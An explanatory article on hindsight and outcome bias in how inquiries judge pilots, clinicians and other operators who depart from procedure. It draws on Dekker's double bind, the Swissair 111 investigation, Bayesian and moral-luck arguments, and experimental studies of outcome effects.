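# Hindsight and outcome bias in judging operators who depart from procedure

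## What it means to depart from procedure, and how outcomes enter the verdict

Pilots, plant operators and clinicians do much of their work under written procedures, but they sometimes depart from them. Colleagues may put such a choice down to skill if the aircraft lands safely or the patient recovers, while an inquiry may list the same choice among the causes of a crash or a death. Psychologists have described two biases that could produce this pattern, hindsight bias and outcome bias. Safety researchers have also long disagreed about what a procedure is and how closely people at work can follow one.

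A procedure is a written instruction for carrying out a task or handling an emergency, such as a before-landing checklist or a hospital's guideline on asthma. Organisations have good reasons to write procedures. In 1842 a train crashed and burned at Meudon, in France, killing fifty-five passengers. Many people could not get out because the controller had locked the carriage doors after departure, and the railway then changed its rule on locking them. Jean-Christophe Le Coze, a French safety researcher, recalls the case in the opening chapter of *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (2024), which he co-edited with Journé. He finds it difficult to imagine that aviation or nuclear power could have become as safe as they are without rules and people who comply with them.

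A departure, or deviation, is any act or omission that differs from what the applicable procedure requires, whatever its reason or outcome. A violation is a deliberate departure. The word "violation" usually carries blame, so some researchers distrust it. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, puts it in inverted commas and argues that hindsight exaggerates the apparent role of violations in accidents. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, object to the label because the same everyday adjustments produce both good and bad results. They contrast work as imagined, the job as managers and procedure-writers picture it, with work as done. They point out that a clinician who read and applied all fifty or more pages of a headache guideline for every patient with a headache would have almost no time left to treat anybody.

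Dekker's main example of routine departure is aircraft maintenance between flights. A mechanic may lack the right tool or part, or may have half an hour to turn round an aircraft with a long list of defects. The supervisor takes the mechanic's signature to mean that he followed the procedures, while the mechanic takes it to mean that he got the job done despite the shortages. Dekker concludes that just as many departures may precede safe outcomes as precede accidents. If so, an investigator who finds a departure before every crash has learned very little, because the same search through uneventful flights would also find departures. Dekker cites two earlier works for this conclusion but gives no counts, so it is better read as a warning about method than as a measured rate. Le Coze adds that the growth of companies' internal rules has made it easier to find a breached rule after an event.

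### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more likely, or more foreseeable, once one knows that it happened. Suppose a pilot flies around a storm by a route that the company manual forbids, after estimating the chance of severe turbulence there at one in twenty. The aircraft meets severe turbulence. A reviewer who has the same weather charts but knows what happened puts the chance at one in three. Knowing the result has made the reviewer overestimate the odds. The review article *Hindsight Bias*, in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, distinguishes three possible components of the error: a distorted memory of what one thought before, a mistaken belief about how likely the event was, and a mistaken belief about one's ability to predict it. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, demonstrated the bias by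 experiment, though two of the three replications in an online atlas, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, failed.

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, beyond what the result reveals about the decision. It can occur even when the judge knows the exact odds. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a man of 55 whose chest pain has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The reader knows the risk and the physician's reasoning is the same in both versions, so a reader who rates the physician lower when the patient dies is letting luck affect the rating.

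Hindsight bias and outcome bias can add up in a real inquiry. A reviewer who has inflated the probability of the bad outcome will think worse of the person who ran the risk, and may then think worse of that person again because things went badly. Baron and Hershey gave their subjects the probabilities to isolate the second step. An outcome effect is any difference in judgement that a different outcome causes. The term is neutral about whether the difference is an error, because a result is sometimes evidence of what the decision-maker knew.

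### Sound decisions and good outcomes

In a passage that Baron and Hershey quote, the decision analyst Ward Edwards calls a decision "a bet" and says its quality depends on the stakes and the odds. A sound decision, in this sense, is the better choice given what the decision-maker knew or should have known at the time. Sound and unsound decisions can each turn out well or badly, which gives four combinations.

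| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sound departure | The operator judged well, and it worked | The operator judged well and had bad luck |
| Unsound departure | The operator judged badly and had good luck | The operator judged badly, and it failed |

Someone who judges a decision by its result alone will reach the right verdict when a good decision turns out well or a bad one turns out badly. Invented figures can illustrate how often that verdict might be wrong. In situation A, following the procedure loses the aircraft (or the plant) 10% of the time, and a particular departure loses it 4% of the time. In situation B, the procedure loses it 4% of the time and the departure 12%. In this example, the operator knows these odds and every loss is equally bad.

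| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss, following the procedure | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of loss, departing from it | 4% | 12% |
| Sound decision | Depart | Follow |
| Losses in 1,000 departures | 40 | 120 |
| Safe returns in 1,000 departures | 960 | 880 |

A judge who looks only at results condemns the 40 sound departures that failed in A and approves the 880 unsound ones that succeeded in B. That makes 920 of the 2,000 verdicts wrong, or 46%.

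Nearly all of the wrong verdicts are undeserved praise, because losses are rare even when the operator chooses badly. The 1,000 departures in B lead to 80 more aircraft losses than following the procedure would have, yet almost nine crews in ten land with the impression that the departure works. Dekker describes how each successful small departure from the written rule can set a new norm in an organisation, and the next departure starts from there.

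Crews who follow the procedure are also subject to chance. If 1,000 crews followed it in A, they would lose 100 aircraft, compared with 40 if they departed from it. The 900 crews who landed safely after following it would probably attract no comment.

### Dekker's double bind

Much of the disagreement about departures is about what a procedure is for, and Dekker describes two models. In the first, a procedure is the best-thought-out way to do a job and therefore the safest. Applying it is simple (if this situation occurs, then this checklist applies). Safety comes from people following procedures, so an organisation should improve it by teaching procedures better and making sure that people follow them. In the second model, a procedure is a resource for action. It cannot cover every circumstance, and people cannot apply it without judgment, so safety comes from their skill in judging when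 and how to adapt it. The organisation should find out why practice differs from procedure and help its people develop that skill.

Dekker supports the first model with a study for an aircraft manufacturer that identified pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. His own objection to searching only among accidents could also be raised against this finding. He cites the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in the United States as evidence against the model, because the firefighters who died were the ones who followed the standing order to carry their tools everywhere. He prefers the second model but grants that procedures can do much to shape safe practice.

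The double bind follows from taking both models seriously. If operators follow a procedure despite signs that it no longer fits, and the outcome is bad, critics can fault them for inflexibility. If they adapt it without full knowledge of the circumstances, and the adaptation fails, critics can fault them for not following it.

In the example above, the crew may not know whether it is in situation A or situation B. If it gives A a probability of *p*, departing loses the aircraft with probability 0.04*p* + 0.12(1 − *p*), and following the procedure loses it with probability 0.10*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*). Departing is safer only when *p* is above 0.08/0.14, or about 57%. A crew that has good reason to put A at 70% should depart, because the chance of loss is then 6.4% rather than 8.2%. If it departs and loses the aircraft, the loss raises the probability of B from 30% to 56%, and a reviewer may struggle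 to believe that a competent crew ever thought A was more likely.

Dekker thinks stricter enforcement does not resolve the bind. People under pressure to comply demand more evidence before they adapt, and evidence takes time to gather. A crew that wants to be 90% sure of A will stay with the procedure at 70%, even though departing from it has better odds. Giving people leeway without training leads to more failed adaptations.

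Dekker's example is Swissair Flight 111, an MD-11 flying from New York to Geneva that crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia on 2 September 1998, killing all 229 people on board. He bases his account on a newspaper article from January 1999. After the pilots noticed a burning smell and then smoke, the co-pilot, who was flying, wanted to descend quickly and proposed jettisoning fuel early to reach a safe landing weight. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on going through the smoke and fire checklists, and delayed the decision on fuel. Each pilot stands for one of the two models. Dekker describes the rule-following as increasingly irrelevant to what was happening to the aircraft, though he acknowledges that the crew could not be sure how bad the damage was or how much time they had.

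The official investigation supports this contrast less than the story suggests. According to the timeline in the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, the pilots made their first urgency call less than four minutes after they noticed the smell, when they were about 66 nautical miles from Halifax. About ten minutes after noticing the smell, they agreed to dump fuel. Aircraft systems began to fail at thirteen and a half minutes, and the aircraft hit the water before twenty-one minutes. The pilots had thought the smoke came from the air conditioning. According to the Board's summary of its findings, the *Swissair 111 Investigation Report*, they did not realize their mistake because the fire was spreading above the ceiling, in a hidden area where the rules required no detector. Their decisions to ready the cabin and dump fuel were consistent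 with what they knew. The Board also calculated a theoretical descent and concluded that they could not have landed safely at Halifax even if they had started trying to at the time of the urgency call.

The crash therefore cannot show that the co-pilot's plan would have saved anyone. It does fit the double bind, perhaps better than Dekker intended. If the crew had dropped the checklists and dived for Halifax, the aircraft would still have crashed, by the Board's calculation, and a critic could have faulted them for dropping the checklists. The captain's insistence on the checklists looks unreasonable mainly to a reader who already knows about the fire.

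Later work describes the same tension in different terms. In a chapter of Le Coze and Journé's collection, David Woods, an American researcher on how people and organisations cope with surprise, contrasts "plan and conform" with "plan and revise". He observes that where the conforming outlook prevails, people generally attribute an incident to the operators' failure to follow the rules, and pressure to conform increases. Woods still sees a need for plans, because people notice that something is abnormal only when it differs from what a plan led them to expect. He adds that studying how operators adapt does not mean approving of every adaptation.

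Two questions remain about any particular departure. One is whether the same act, on the same information, gets opposite verdicts when only the result differs. The other is whether anyone can judge the act before the result is known, or afterwards as if it were still unknown. Just-culture policies, which base an organisation's response on the kind of conduct and not on the harm, rest on the assumption that someone can.

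## When an outcome is fair evidence about a decision

A bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, because bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do. Thinking worse of a decision because it turned out badly is therefore not always a mistake. Hershey and Baron, the psychologists who demonstrated outcome bias, argued in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992) that a result can be a valid, if imperfect, sign of a decision's quality whenever the decision-maker had, or should have had, more information than the judge.

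Baron and Hershey accept that a judge may use an outcome to infer what only the decision-maker knew, which they call "actor information". Suppose a captain lands with a landing-gear warning light on, although the manual requires a diversion to a longer runway. The captain heard and felt the gear come down, but the reviewer has only a written report that mentions the light. If the gear collapses, the reviewer can reasonably suspect that the gear had sounded wrong and that the captain landed anyway. If it holds, the reviewer can suppose that it probably sounded normal.

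### How much a result should change the judge's mind

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The judge starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In *Hindsight Evidence*, a law-review essay on when courts should consider outcomes, Wittlin (2016) applies the rule to decisions. A result is evidence about a decision only if the ratio differs from one.

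Suppose that half of all departures from procedure are sound and half unsound. Sound departures fail 4% of the time and unsound ones 12%, as in situations A and B above. The judge knows these rates but cannot tell which kind of departure a crew has made. A failure is three times as probable if the departure was unsound, so after a failure the odds are three to one that it was unsound, and the chance that it was sound falls from 50% to 25%. A success is almost equally probable either way (96% against 88%), so it raises the chance that the departure was sound only to about 52%.

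A bad outcome is more informative than a good one here because failures are rare. Wittlin illustrates the rule with 200 imaginary decisions, half of them good, in which 25% of the good decisions and 75% of the bad ones turn out badly. With those figures, good and bad outcomes are equally informative. The table compares them with the figures above and two variations. In every row, a failure is three times as likely after an unsound decision as after a sound one.

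| Failure rate, sound / unsound | Chance sound, before the result | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 75% (Wittlin's example) | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 4% / 12% | 50% | 25% | 52% |
| 0.1% / 0.3% | 50% | 25% | 50.05% |
| 4% / 12%, most departures sound | 90% | 75% | 91% |

Safe results add up slowly as evidence that a departure is sound. If a crew always makes the same kind of departure, and each result is independent of the last, it takes 13 successes in a row to raise the chance of soundness from 50% to 75%. A single failure lowers it from 50% to 25%. At failure rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, the same rise takes about 550 successes. A captain who defends a shortcut because it has worked fifty times therefore has a good argument at the higher failure rates, where the chance of soundness reaches about 99%, but a weak one at the lower rates, where it reaches only 52.5%.

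Praise for a departure that worked will therefore usually rest on weaker evidence than criticism of one that failed, but the criticism can still go too far. In *Judgment by Outcomes*, a reply to Hershey and Baron, Lipshitz (1995) objected that their argument relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. This fallacy takes the premise that bad decisions lead to bad results and concludes that a bad result must have come from a bad decision. The objection succeeds against a judge who infers a bad decision from the failure alone. But a judge who uses Bayes' rule must also consider how common unsound departures were to begin with. If nine in ten departures are sound among experienced crews who depart from procedure only for good reason, a failed departure by one of those crews is still sound three times out of four, as the last row of the table shows.

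Sometimes an outcome is no evidence about a decision. If neither pilot's plan could have saved Swissair 111, the likelihood ratio is one, and the crash cannot count against either choice. Wittlin discusses a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain before a dry Saturday. If it stayed dry for a reason no meteorologist could have foreseen, the dry day does not count against the forecast. But a reviewer who does not know why it stayed dry may reasonably think a little less of the forecaster.

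### When the judge knows what the operator knew

Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, sets two conditions for using a result as evidence of what someone else knew. The person must have been in a position to know something about the risk, and must now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. He illustrates the inference with a proposed experiment. One urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black, and another holds 25 red and 75 black. The experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball, shows it only to group 1 and puts it back. Group 1 should think there is a 75% chance that the urn is the mostly red one if the ball was red, and a 25% chance if it was black. Group 2 did not see the ball and should consider the two colours equally likely.

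The experimenter then draws another ball in front of everyone, and it is red. Group 2 should now give the mostly red urn a probability of 75%. The chance that group 1's private ball was red becomes 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. If the mostly red urn represents a dangerous machine, group 2 has good reason to think it more likely that group 1 saw signs of danger.

But if someone tells group 2 that the private ball was black, group 1's belief before the public draw must have been 25%, whatever colour came out afterwards. The public ball is still evidence about the urn, but no longer about what group 1 believed. Sanchirico makes the general point that an outcome is a proxy for what the person knew, and has no further value once the judge can establish that knowledge by other means.

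The same holds for departures from procedure. In situation A, 40 sound departures failed. A judge who started from even odds and knew only the failure rates and the result would give each a 25% chance of being sound. With a complete file on each, the judge could see that all 40 were sound.

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden agrees that a result is evidence of what someone knew, since a long-serving railway employee will have noticed things that no short briefing can convey to a juror. He argues that a result can also inform a judge who has all the same evidence, because the judge may still be unsure what that evidence supports. In one of his examples, the judge has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten how to do one step of the statistics. One way of doing it gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. Learning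 that an exposed person developed the cancer is then strong evidence for the first calculation, even though the original data have not changed.

Hedden also defends the point with a rule of probability theory that if A makes B more probable, then B makes A more probable. For example, learning that the evidence strongly supported a leak should make an investigator more confident that there was one, so learning that there was a leak should make the investigator more confident that the evidence strongly supported it. This can apply even to an investigator who has every reading the control-room crew had, since the investigator may still be unsure how strongly those readings supported a leak. The outcome adds nothing only for a judge who knows both what the operator knew and how strongly it favoured each course of action. Hedden allows that people may adjust their judgments too much.

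Hedden accuses psychologists of a "fallacy fallacy", meaning that they think something is a fallacy when it is not. Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, defends the psychologists. He restates Hedden's main points as two principles and argues that researchers have often recognised them, used them in their explanations and designed studies around them. He concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases, and he sets out principles for deciding when a study is evidence of bias. As Baron and Hershey had pointed out in 1988, a difference in ratings cannot establish bias by itself, because the outcome may have changed what people believed about the decision-maker's information.

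Sanchirico doubts that Baron and Hershey's experiments fully ruled this out, because a reader might imagine that the physician had noticed something about the particular patient. Baron and Hershey concede that people may not believe what they are told about the decision-maker's information, but they count that disbelief as bias too, unless there is a good reason for it. Sanchirico also worries that removing hindsight bias alone could make verdicts less accurate. People may infer less from results than they fairly could, and hindsight bias would then partly make up for the error.

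The judge's information is often incomplete, and courts have disagreed about what to do then. Wittlin describes *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 United States appeals court case. A police officer approached a car carrying a robbery suspect, saw the driver reach into his coat, and shot him dead. The driver was unarmed. The majority held that this fact was irrelevant to whether the officer had acted reasonably, because the jury must not have more information than he had when he fired. The dissenters thought the fact could help the jury work out how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

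Wittlin resolves the conflict by separating two tasks. A jury has to establish the circumstances in which someone acted, and then judge the action in those circumstances. The outcome can help with the first task but should play no part in the second, so each side in *Sherrod* had a valid concern. On this view, how much a reviewer should rely on the outcome depends heavily on the records. The outcome adds little when there is full instrument data and a recording of what the crew said, but it may add a good deal after an incident on a hospital ward where the only evidence is people's memories.

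### Moral luck

A result might also directly affect how much blame someone deserves, even when it is not evidence of anything else. Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" for this possibility, and Nagel (1976), in *Moral luck*, classified its forms. Moral luck occurs when it is correct to judge people morally even though a significant part of what they are judged for was beyond their control. In one standard example, two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver encounters a child in the road.

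People tend to blame the driver who kills the child more than the driver who doesn't. Bayes' rule cannot justify the difference, because we have assumed that both drivers were equally careless. Hindsight bias may explain some of it. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń found that harmful outcomes raised people's estimates of how probable the harm had been. Any remaining extra blame is either a mistake or a sign that results count in their own right.

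Williams's best-known example is a partly fictional version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint without knowing whether he will succeed. Williams thinks our judgement of the choice will depend on how it turns out. Nagel calls this resultant luck, and also describes luck in circumstances, in character and in the causes of what people do. Hartman, in *In Defense of Moral Luck*, illustrates luck in circumstances with two corrupt judges who would both take a bribe, but only one is ever offered one. Similarly, two crews might both be ready to skip a checklist in an emergency, but only one ever has an emergency.

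The opposing view starts from the principle that people are morally responsible only for what is under their control, which the textbook chapter *Responsibility and Moral Luck* calls the control principle. Adam Smith held that praise and blame ultimately belong to a person's intentions, though he noticed that people do not judge that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes judging by intentions as tempting but difficult to defend, because luck also affects intentions. Nagel argues that luck affects everything on which people's actions depend. Someone who refuses to blame the unlucky driver for the child's presence therefore has to explain why it is fair to blame anyone for a reckless temperament that they did not choose. Defenders of the control principle have to say where control begins, whereas Hartman accepts that luck can make a person more blameworthy.

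Philosophers have not settled whether a bad outcome makes a person more blameworthy, but much of what matters about departures from procedure does not depend on the answer. Two drivers who neglect the same brake check run the same risk, so neither makes the worse decision, even if one deserves more blame. Extra blame is also harder to defend when the person did nothing wrong. The textbook chapter describes two equally careful drivers, one of whom hits a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly, and notes that people tend to blame that driver anyway. An operator whose sound departure fails is much more like that careful driver than like one who neglected the brakes.

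### Four questions in one verdict

When an inquiry calls a departure wrong, it may be judging whether the decision was sound, whether the person was at fault, what sanction or praise is due, or what other people should learn. Suppose a nurse gives a second dose of a drug an hour earlier than the ward's protocol allows, because the patient is getting worse and the doctor on call does not answer. The patient has a rare reaction and dies.

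Whether the decision was sound depends on how the risk of an early dose compared with the risk of waiting, given what the nurse knew or should have known. The death is some evidence that there were warning signs if the notes are incomplete, but not if they are complete and the reviewer knows how to interpret them.

Whether the nurse was at fault is a separate question from whether the decision was sound. If the nurse gave an early dose without looking at the chart, and the chart happened to support it, the decision was sound but the nurse was still at fault for being careless. An unsound decision can be excusable, for example if the hospital had taught its nurses the wrong dose. Whether the death adds to the nurse's blame depends on whether one accepts resultant moral luck.

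An organisation may have practical reasons to tie sanctions to harm. Baron and Hershey think it makes sense, as a general rule, to punish people more severely when the consequences are worse, because it is usually hard to find out what they knew and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. The rule might also set a clearer precedent for others. But it also punishes operators who decided well and had bad luck. Operators who expected punishment only for failed departures would have a reason to stick to the procedure when departing from it was safer.

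Results matter most for learning, even when nobody decided badly. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. If the proportion of red cards is unknown, each draw is informative, but someone who draws from an ordinary deck and puts each card back learns nothing new about it. If the hospital does not know how often early doses cause the reaction, the death is useful evidence of the rate, and the hospital may tighten its protocol without criticising the nurse. It would also need to count the early doses that did no harm. Baron and Hershey remark that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policy decisions that turn out well. An organisation that investigated only failures would examine 160 of the 2,000 departures in situations A and B and miss most of the unsound ones.

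## Experiments on how outcomes change the rating of a decision

An experimenter can test whether an outcome alone changes how people rate a decision by writing a short account of the decision, called a vignette, and giving it two endings. If the experimenter assigns the endings to readers at random and the two groups' ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the ending caused the difference. Some experimenters instead show both endings to the same people, which affects the size of the effect.

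### How probable an outcome seems afterwards

In experiments published in 1975, Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and asked how probable each of four outcomes was. One passage described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas were few but fought on ground that suited them, and the older British commanders had learned to fight on the plains. One group of 20 students read only the passage. Four other groups of 20 also read a final sentence, which gave each group a different outcome as the true one, although three of the four sentences were false.

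| Outcome | Average probability, no outcome reported | Average probability, this outcome reported |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, using four different events. Students rated the reported outcome as more probable in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed how they judged the evidence. In another run of the Gurkha version, students rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.8 among those who believed the British had won and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had.

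A higher probability can be reasonable, because someone who hears that the British won has learned something about such campaigns. Fischhoff also concedes that nobody can say what the right probability was for an event that happened once. His other two experiments avoid this difficulty. In one, 80 students read an outcome and tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. In the other, students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. Knowing more about the campaign helps with neither task, yet students who had read an outcome gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by 9.2 points in the first of these experiments and 8.7 points in the second.

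The replications that FORRT lists found effects of different sizes. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of *d* = 0.60, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Seda and colleagues repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil for a 2025 preprint, also titled *Hindsight Bias*, and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, *d* was 0.12. These results are too inconsistent to assume that every reviewer who knows an outcome will overestimate its probability by ten points.

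### The same odds with a different result

In the first experiment by Baron and Hershey, 20 American undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions, including the heart operation described earlier. The scale ran from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). Each student saw both endings of a case, placed far apart in the questionnaire.

Decisions that succeeded scored 0.70 points higher on average than identical decisions that failed. Students rated the two decisions the same in 46% of pairs, the successful one higher in 44%, and the failed one higher in 9%. Many of them said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. When the experimenters asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account, seven said no and one was unsure. Those seven had still rated the successes higher.

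Sanchirico objected that a student might suspect the physician knew more about the patient than the vignette disclosed. That suspicion cannot easily explain the third experiment, in which 40 students rated choices between gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel, whose result nobody could know in advance. In one case, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

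The same experiment included versions in which the man takes the $200 and then learns what the gamble would have paid. Students rated this choice at 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won. The outcome of a rejected option can therefore also affect how people rate a decision. By analogy, a crew that followed its checklist and lost the aircraft might look worse if investigators later found that departing from the checklist would have saved it.

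Baron and Hershey also asked 29 students to predict a physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. The instructions said that the physician had no more relevant information than the students did, and that someone else performed the operation. Among students who thought the outcome should not affect their predictions, the average was still 3.4 points higher after a good outcome. This difference was small, and there was none in 62% of pairs.

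In their last experiment, each of 111 students saw only one result. A fellow student makes two bets for both of them, and each red card wins them $20 apiece. In one version, the fellow student first draws from a "mystery deck" with an unknown proportion of red cards, then switches to an ordinary deck, half of which is red. Switching is the worse choice after a red card, which suggests that the mystery deck contains more red cards than black, and the better choice after a black card. The student who drew two black cards therefore made a better decision than the one who drew two red cards.

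The participants tended to trust the winner more anyway. Of the 29 who read about two red cards, 13 became more willing to let the fellow student choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two black cards, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Few participants mentioned that the first card was informative, so most may not have realised that the loser had chosen better.

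One explanation for these results is that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it, so that a death on the operating table, for example, makes the risk of surgery seem a stronger reason against operating. Baron and Hershey tested this with 41 students, who rated the importance of the arguments for and against each decision. A good outcome increased the weight students gave to the arguments in favour when a physician had decided to operate. It had no clear effect on that weight when the patient had decided, but students still rated the patient's decision higher after a success. Shifting attention can therefore be only part of the explanation.

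### A replication with 692 people

The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, so its estimate of the effect was imprecise. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 online participants after registering their hypotheses and methods. They used only the heart operation case, and each participant read one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants had to answer questions about the case correctly before they could rate the decision. The table compares their average ratings with the original ones for the same case.

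| Who decided, and the result | Baron and Hershey: each person rated every version | Aiyer and colleagues: each person rated one version |
|---|---|---|
| Physician, success | 0.85 | 1.81 |
| Physician, failure | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Patient, success | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Patient, failure | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The effect was *d* = 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original study. The new design may explain much of the increase, because someone who reads only about the failure has no earlier rating to repeat. But the studies also had different participants and calculated *d* differently, so Aiyer and colleagues advise caution in comparing them. The new design is closer to a real inquiry, whose members normally see only the actual outcome.

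On average, participants did not condemn the decisions that failed, since a rating of 0.45 lies between "the decision and its opposite are equally good" and "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too". Failure also made them disagree more. The standard deviation of their ratings for the physician's decision was 0.84 after a success and 1.55 after a failure.

Unlike most of the students in 1988, these participants generally thought the outcome should count. Only 44 of the 705 who completed the survey said it probably or definitely should not, and even those 44 rated successes 0.75 points higher than failures. The majority may have been consistently applying a different standard for what makes a decision good. But they gave this opinion after rating a decision whose outcome they knew, so some may have been justifying the rating they had just given.

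Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants how responsible the decision-maker was for the decision to operate. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 6.01 after a success and 5.51 after a failure, although the researchers had expected failure to increase the ratings. Participants apparently gave people more credit for decisions that worked than responsibility for decisions that did not. The question did not mention blame, so the result does not contradict the tendency to blame an unlucky driver more than a lucky one. But the result makes it harder to argue that people rate failed decisions lower because they hold the decision-maker more responsible for them, and the researchers found no support for that explanation in a further analysis.

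Participants also rated whether most people in the same situation would have gone ahead with the operation. The average answer was 4.04 out of 5 after a success and 3.78 after a failure. In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for about 15% of the outcome effect, though the experimenters say the finding needs replication. The difference between the averages is small, but it could matter in workplaces where managers ask whether a comparable colleague might have done the same, because managers who know that a decision failed may be slightly less inclined to answer yes.

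Neither version of the experiment included readers who learned no outcome. The difference in ratings between success and failure could therefore mean that success raised the ratings, that failure lowered them, or both.

### Professionals judging professionals

Students and online volunteers rarely judge medical decisions, and trained reviewers might do better. In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began a project that examined closed claims to find out what had caused patients' injuries. Independent reviewers judged how much substandard care had contributed. Because the project depended on these reviewers, its investigators looked for bias in their judgements, according to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a meeting report from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation.

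Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge whether care had been appropriate in 21 cases where a patient had come to harm. The cases covered eight classes of anaesthetic complication. The researchers classified each injury as temporary or permanent and wrote a second version of the case, changing only the injury to a plausible one of the opposite severity. The anaesthesiologists judged the care inadequate more often when the injury was permanent, as van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*.

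Every patient in these cases was injured, so the experiment compared a bad outcome with a worse one. This is closer to the work of accident investigators, who seldom examine cases in which nobody was harmed. But a short case summary leaves things out, so a reader could reasonably take a permanent injury as evidence of something the anaesthesiologist knew, such as how long the patient went without oxygen.

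van Sassen and colleagues carried out their own experiment at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, with 62 doctors who supervise residents training as general practitioners. The supervisors had been medical specialists for almost 20 years on average. Each read six vignettes in which a resident chose between two plausible diagnoses. In one, a patient is short of breath, and the resident prescribes antibiotics for pneumonia without considering or testing for a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). The patient recovers in one version. In the other, the patient gets worse because there was an embolism. Each supervisor read three vignettes with good endings and three with bad ones, and did not know the purpose of the study.

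The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good ending and 5.25 after a bad one. The lowest pass mark in the Dutch system is 6, so a one-point difference can decide whether a resident passes. Either score could be biased. The resident overlooked the other diagnosis in both versions, and the supervisors may have been too generous when the patient recovered. As in the heart-operation experiments, nobody scored a vignette without an ending, so there is no baseline to compare the two scores with.

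The supervisors also wrote feedback, which the researchers divided into separate points. Bad outcomes led to 31% more negative points (2.35 per case, against 1.80), while the number of positive points hardly changed. About 97% of the points concerned the resident's diagnostic process rather than the outcome. A reader would therefore see detailed criticism of the resident's reasoning and little sign that the outcome had influenced it. An accident report that discusses only what the crew did could have the same problem. Writing the feedback did not help the supervisors correct for the outcome, and the gap was the same when they scored the residents again afterwards.

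van Sassen and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier study by Zwaan and others. Physicians reviewing an ambiguous case identified twice as many errors when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, although the diagnostic process was identical.

Some of these differences might reflect the legitimate learning that Hedden defends, but the resident's failure to test for an embolism was just as visible in the version where the patient recovered.

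### One psychiatric case with three endings

Scores show that knowing the ending changes a judgement, but not how a reviewer reinterprets the case. For *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave focus groups of doctors in north-west England and north Wales a psychiatric vignette based on a real case from a public database of homicide investigations. Each group first discussed the patient's risks and how to manage them without knowing what had happened. Halfway through, the researchers revealed one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no adverse incident.

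Before they knew the ending, the doctors saw a potential for serious harm, particularly to other people, and favoured admitting the patient to hospital. Learning the ending did not change their preferred plan, but it did change how they assessed the case. Doctors who heard of a homicide began to emphasise passages about risk to others that they had given less attention before, much as Fischhoff's students gave more weight to facts that fitted the reported outcome. Doctors who heard that nothing had gone wrong thought much better of the original management plan. Those who heard of a suicide said that the risk to others was difficult to assess and that they had been too sensitive to it.

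Some doctors also became less confident in their own plan when the outcome surprised them. A doctor might therefore recommend the same treatment before and after learning the outcome, yet become more or less critical of a colleague who chose differently. These preliminary findings come from ten participants in a conference abstract, so they are more useful for describing how people reinterpret a case than for estimating how often they do.

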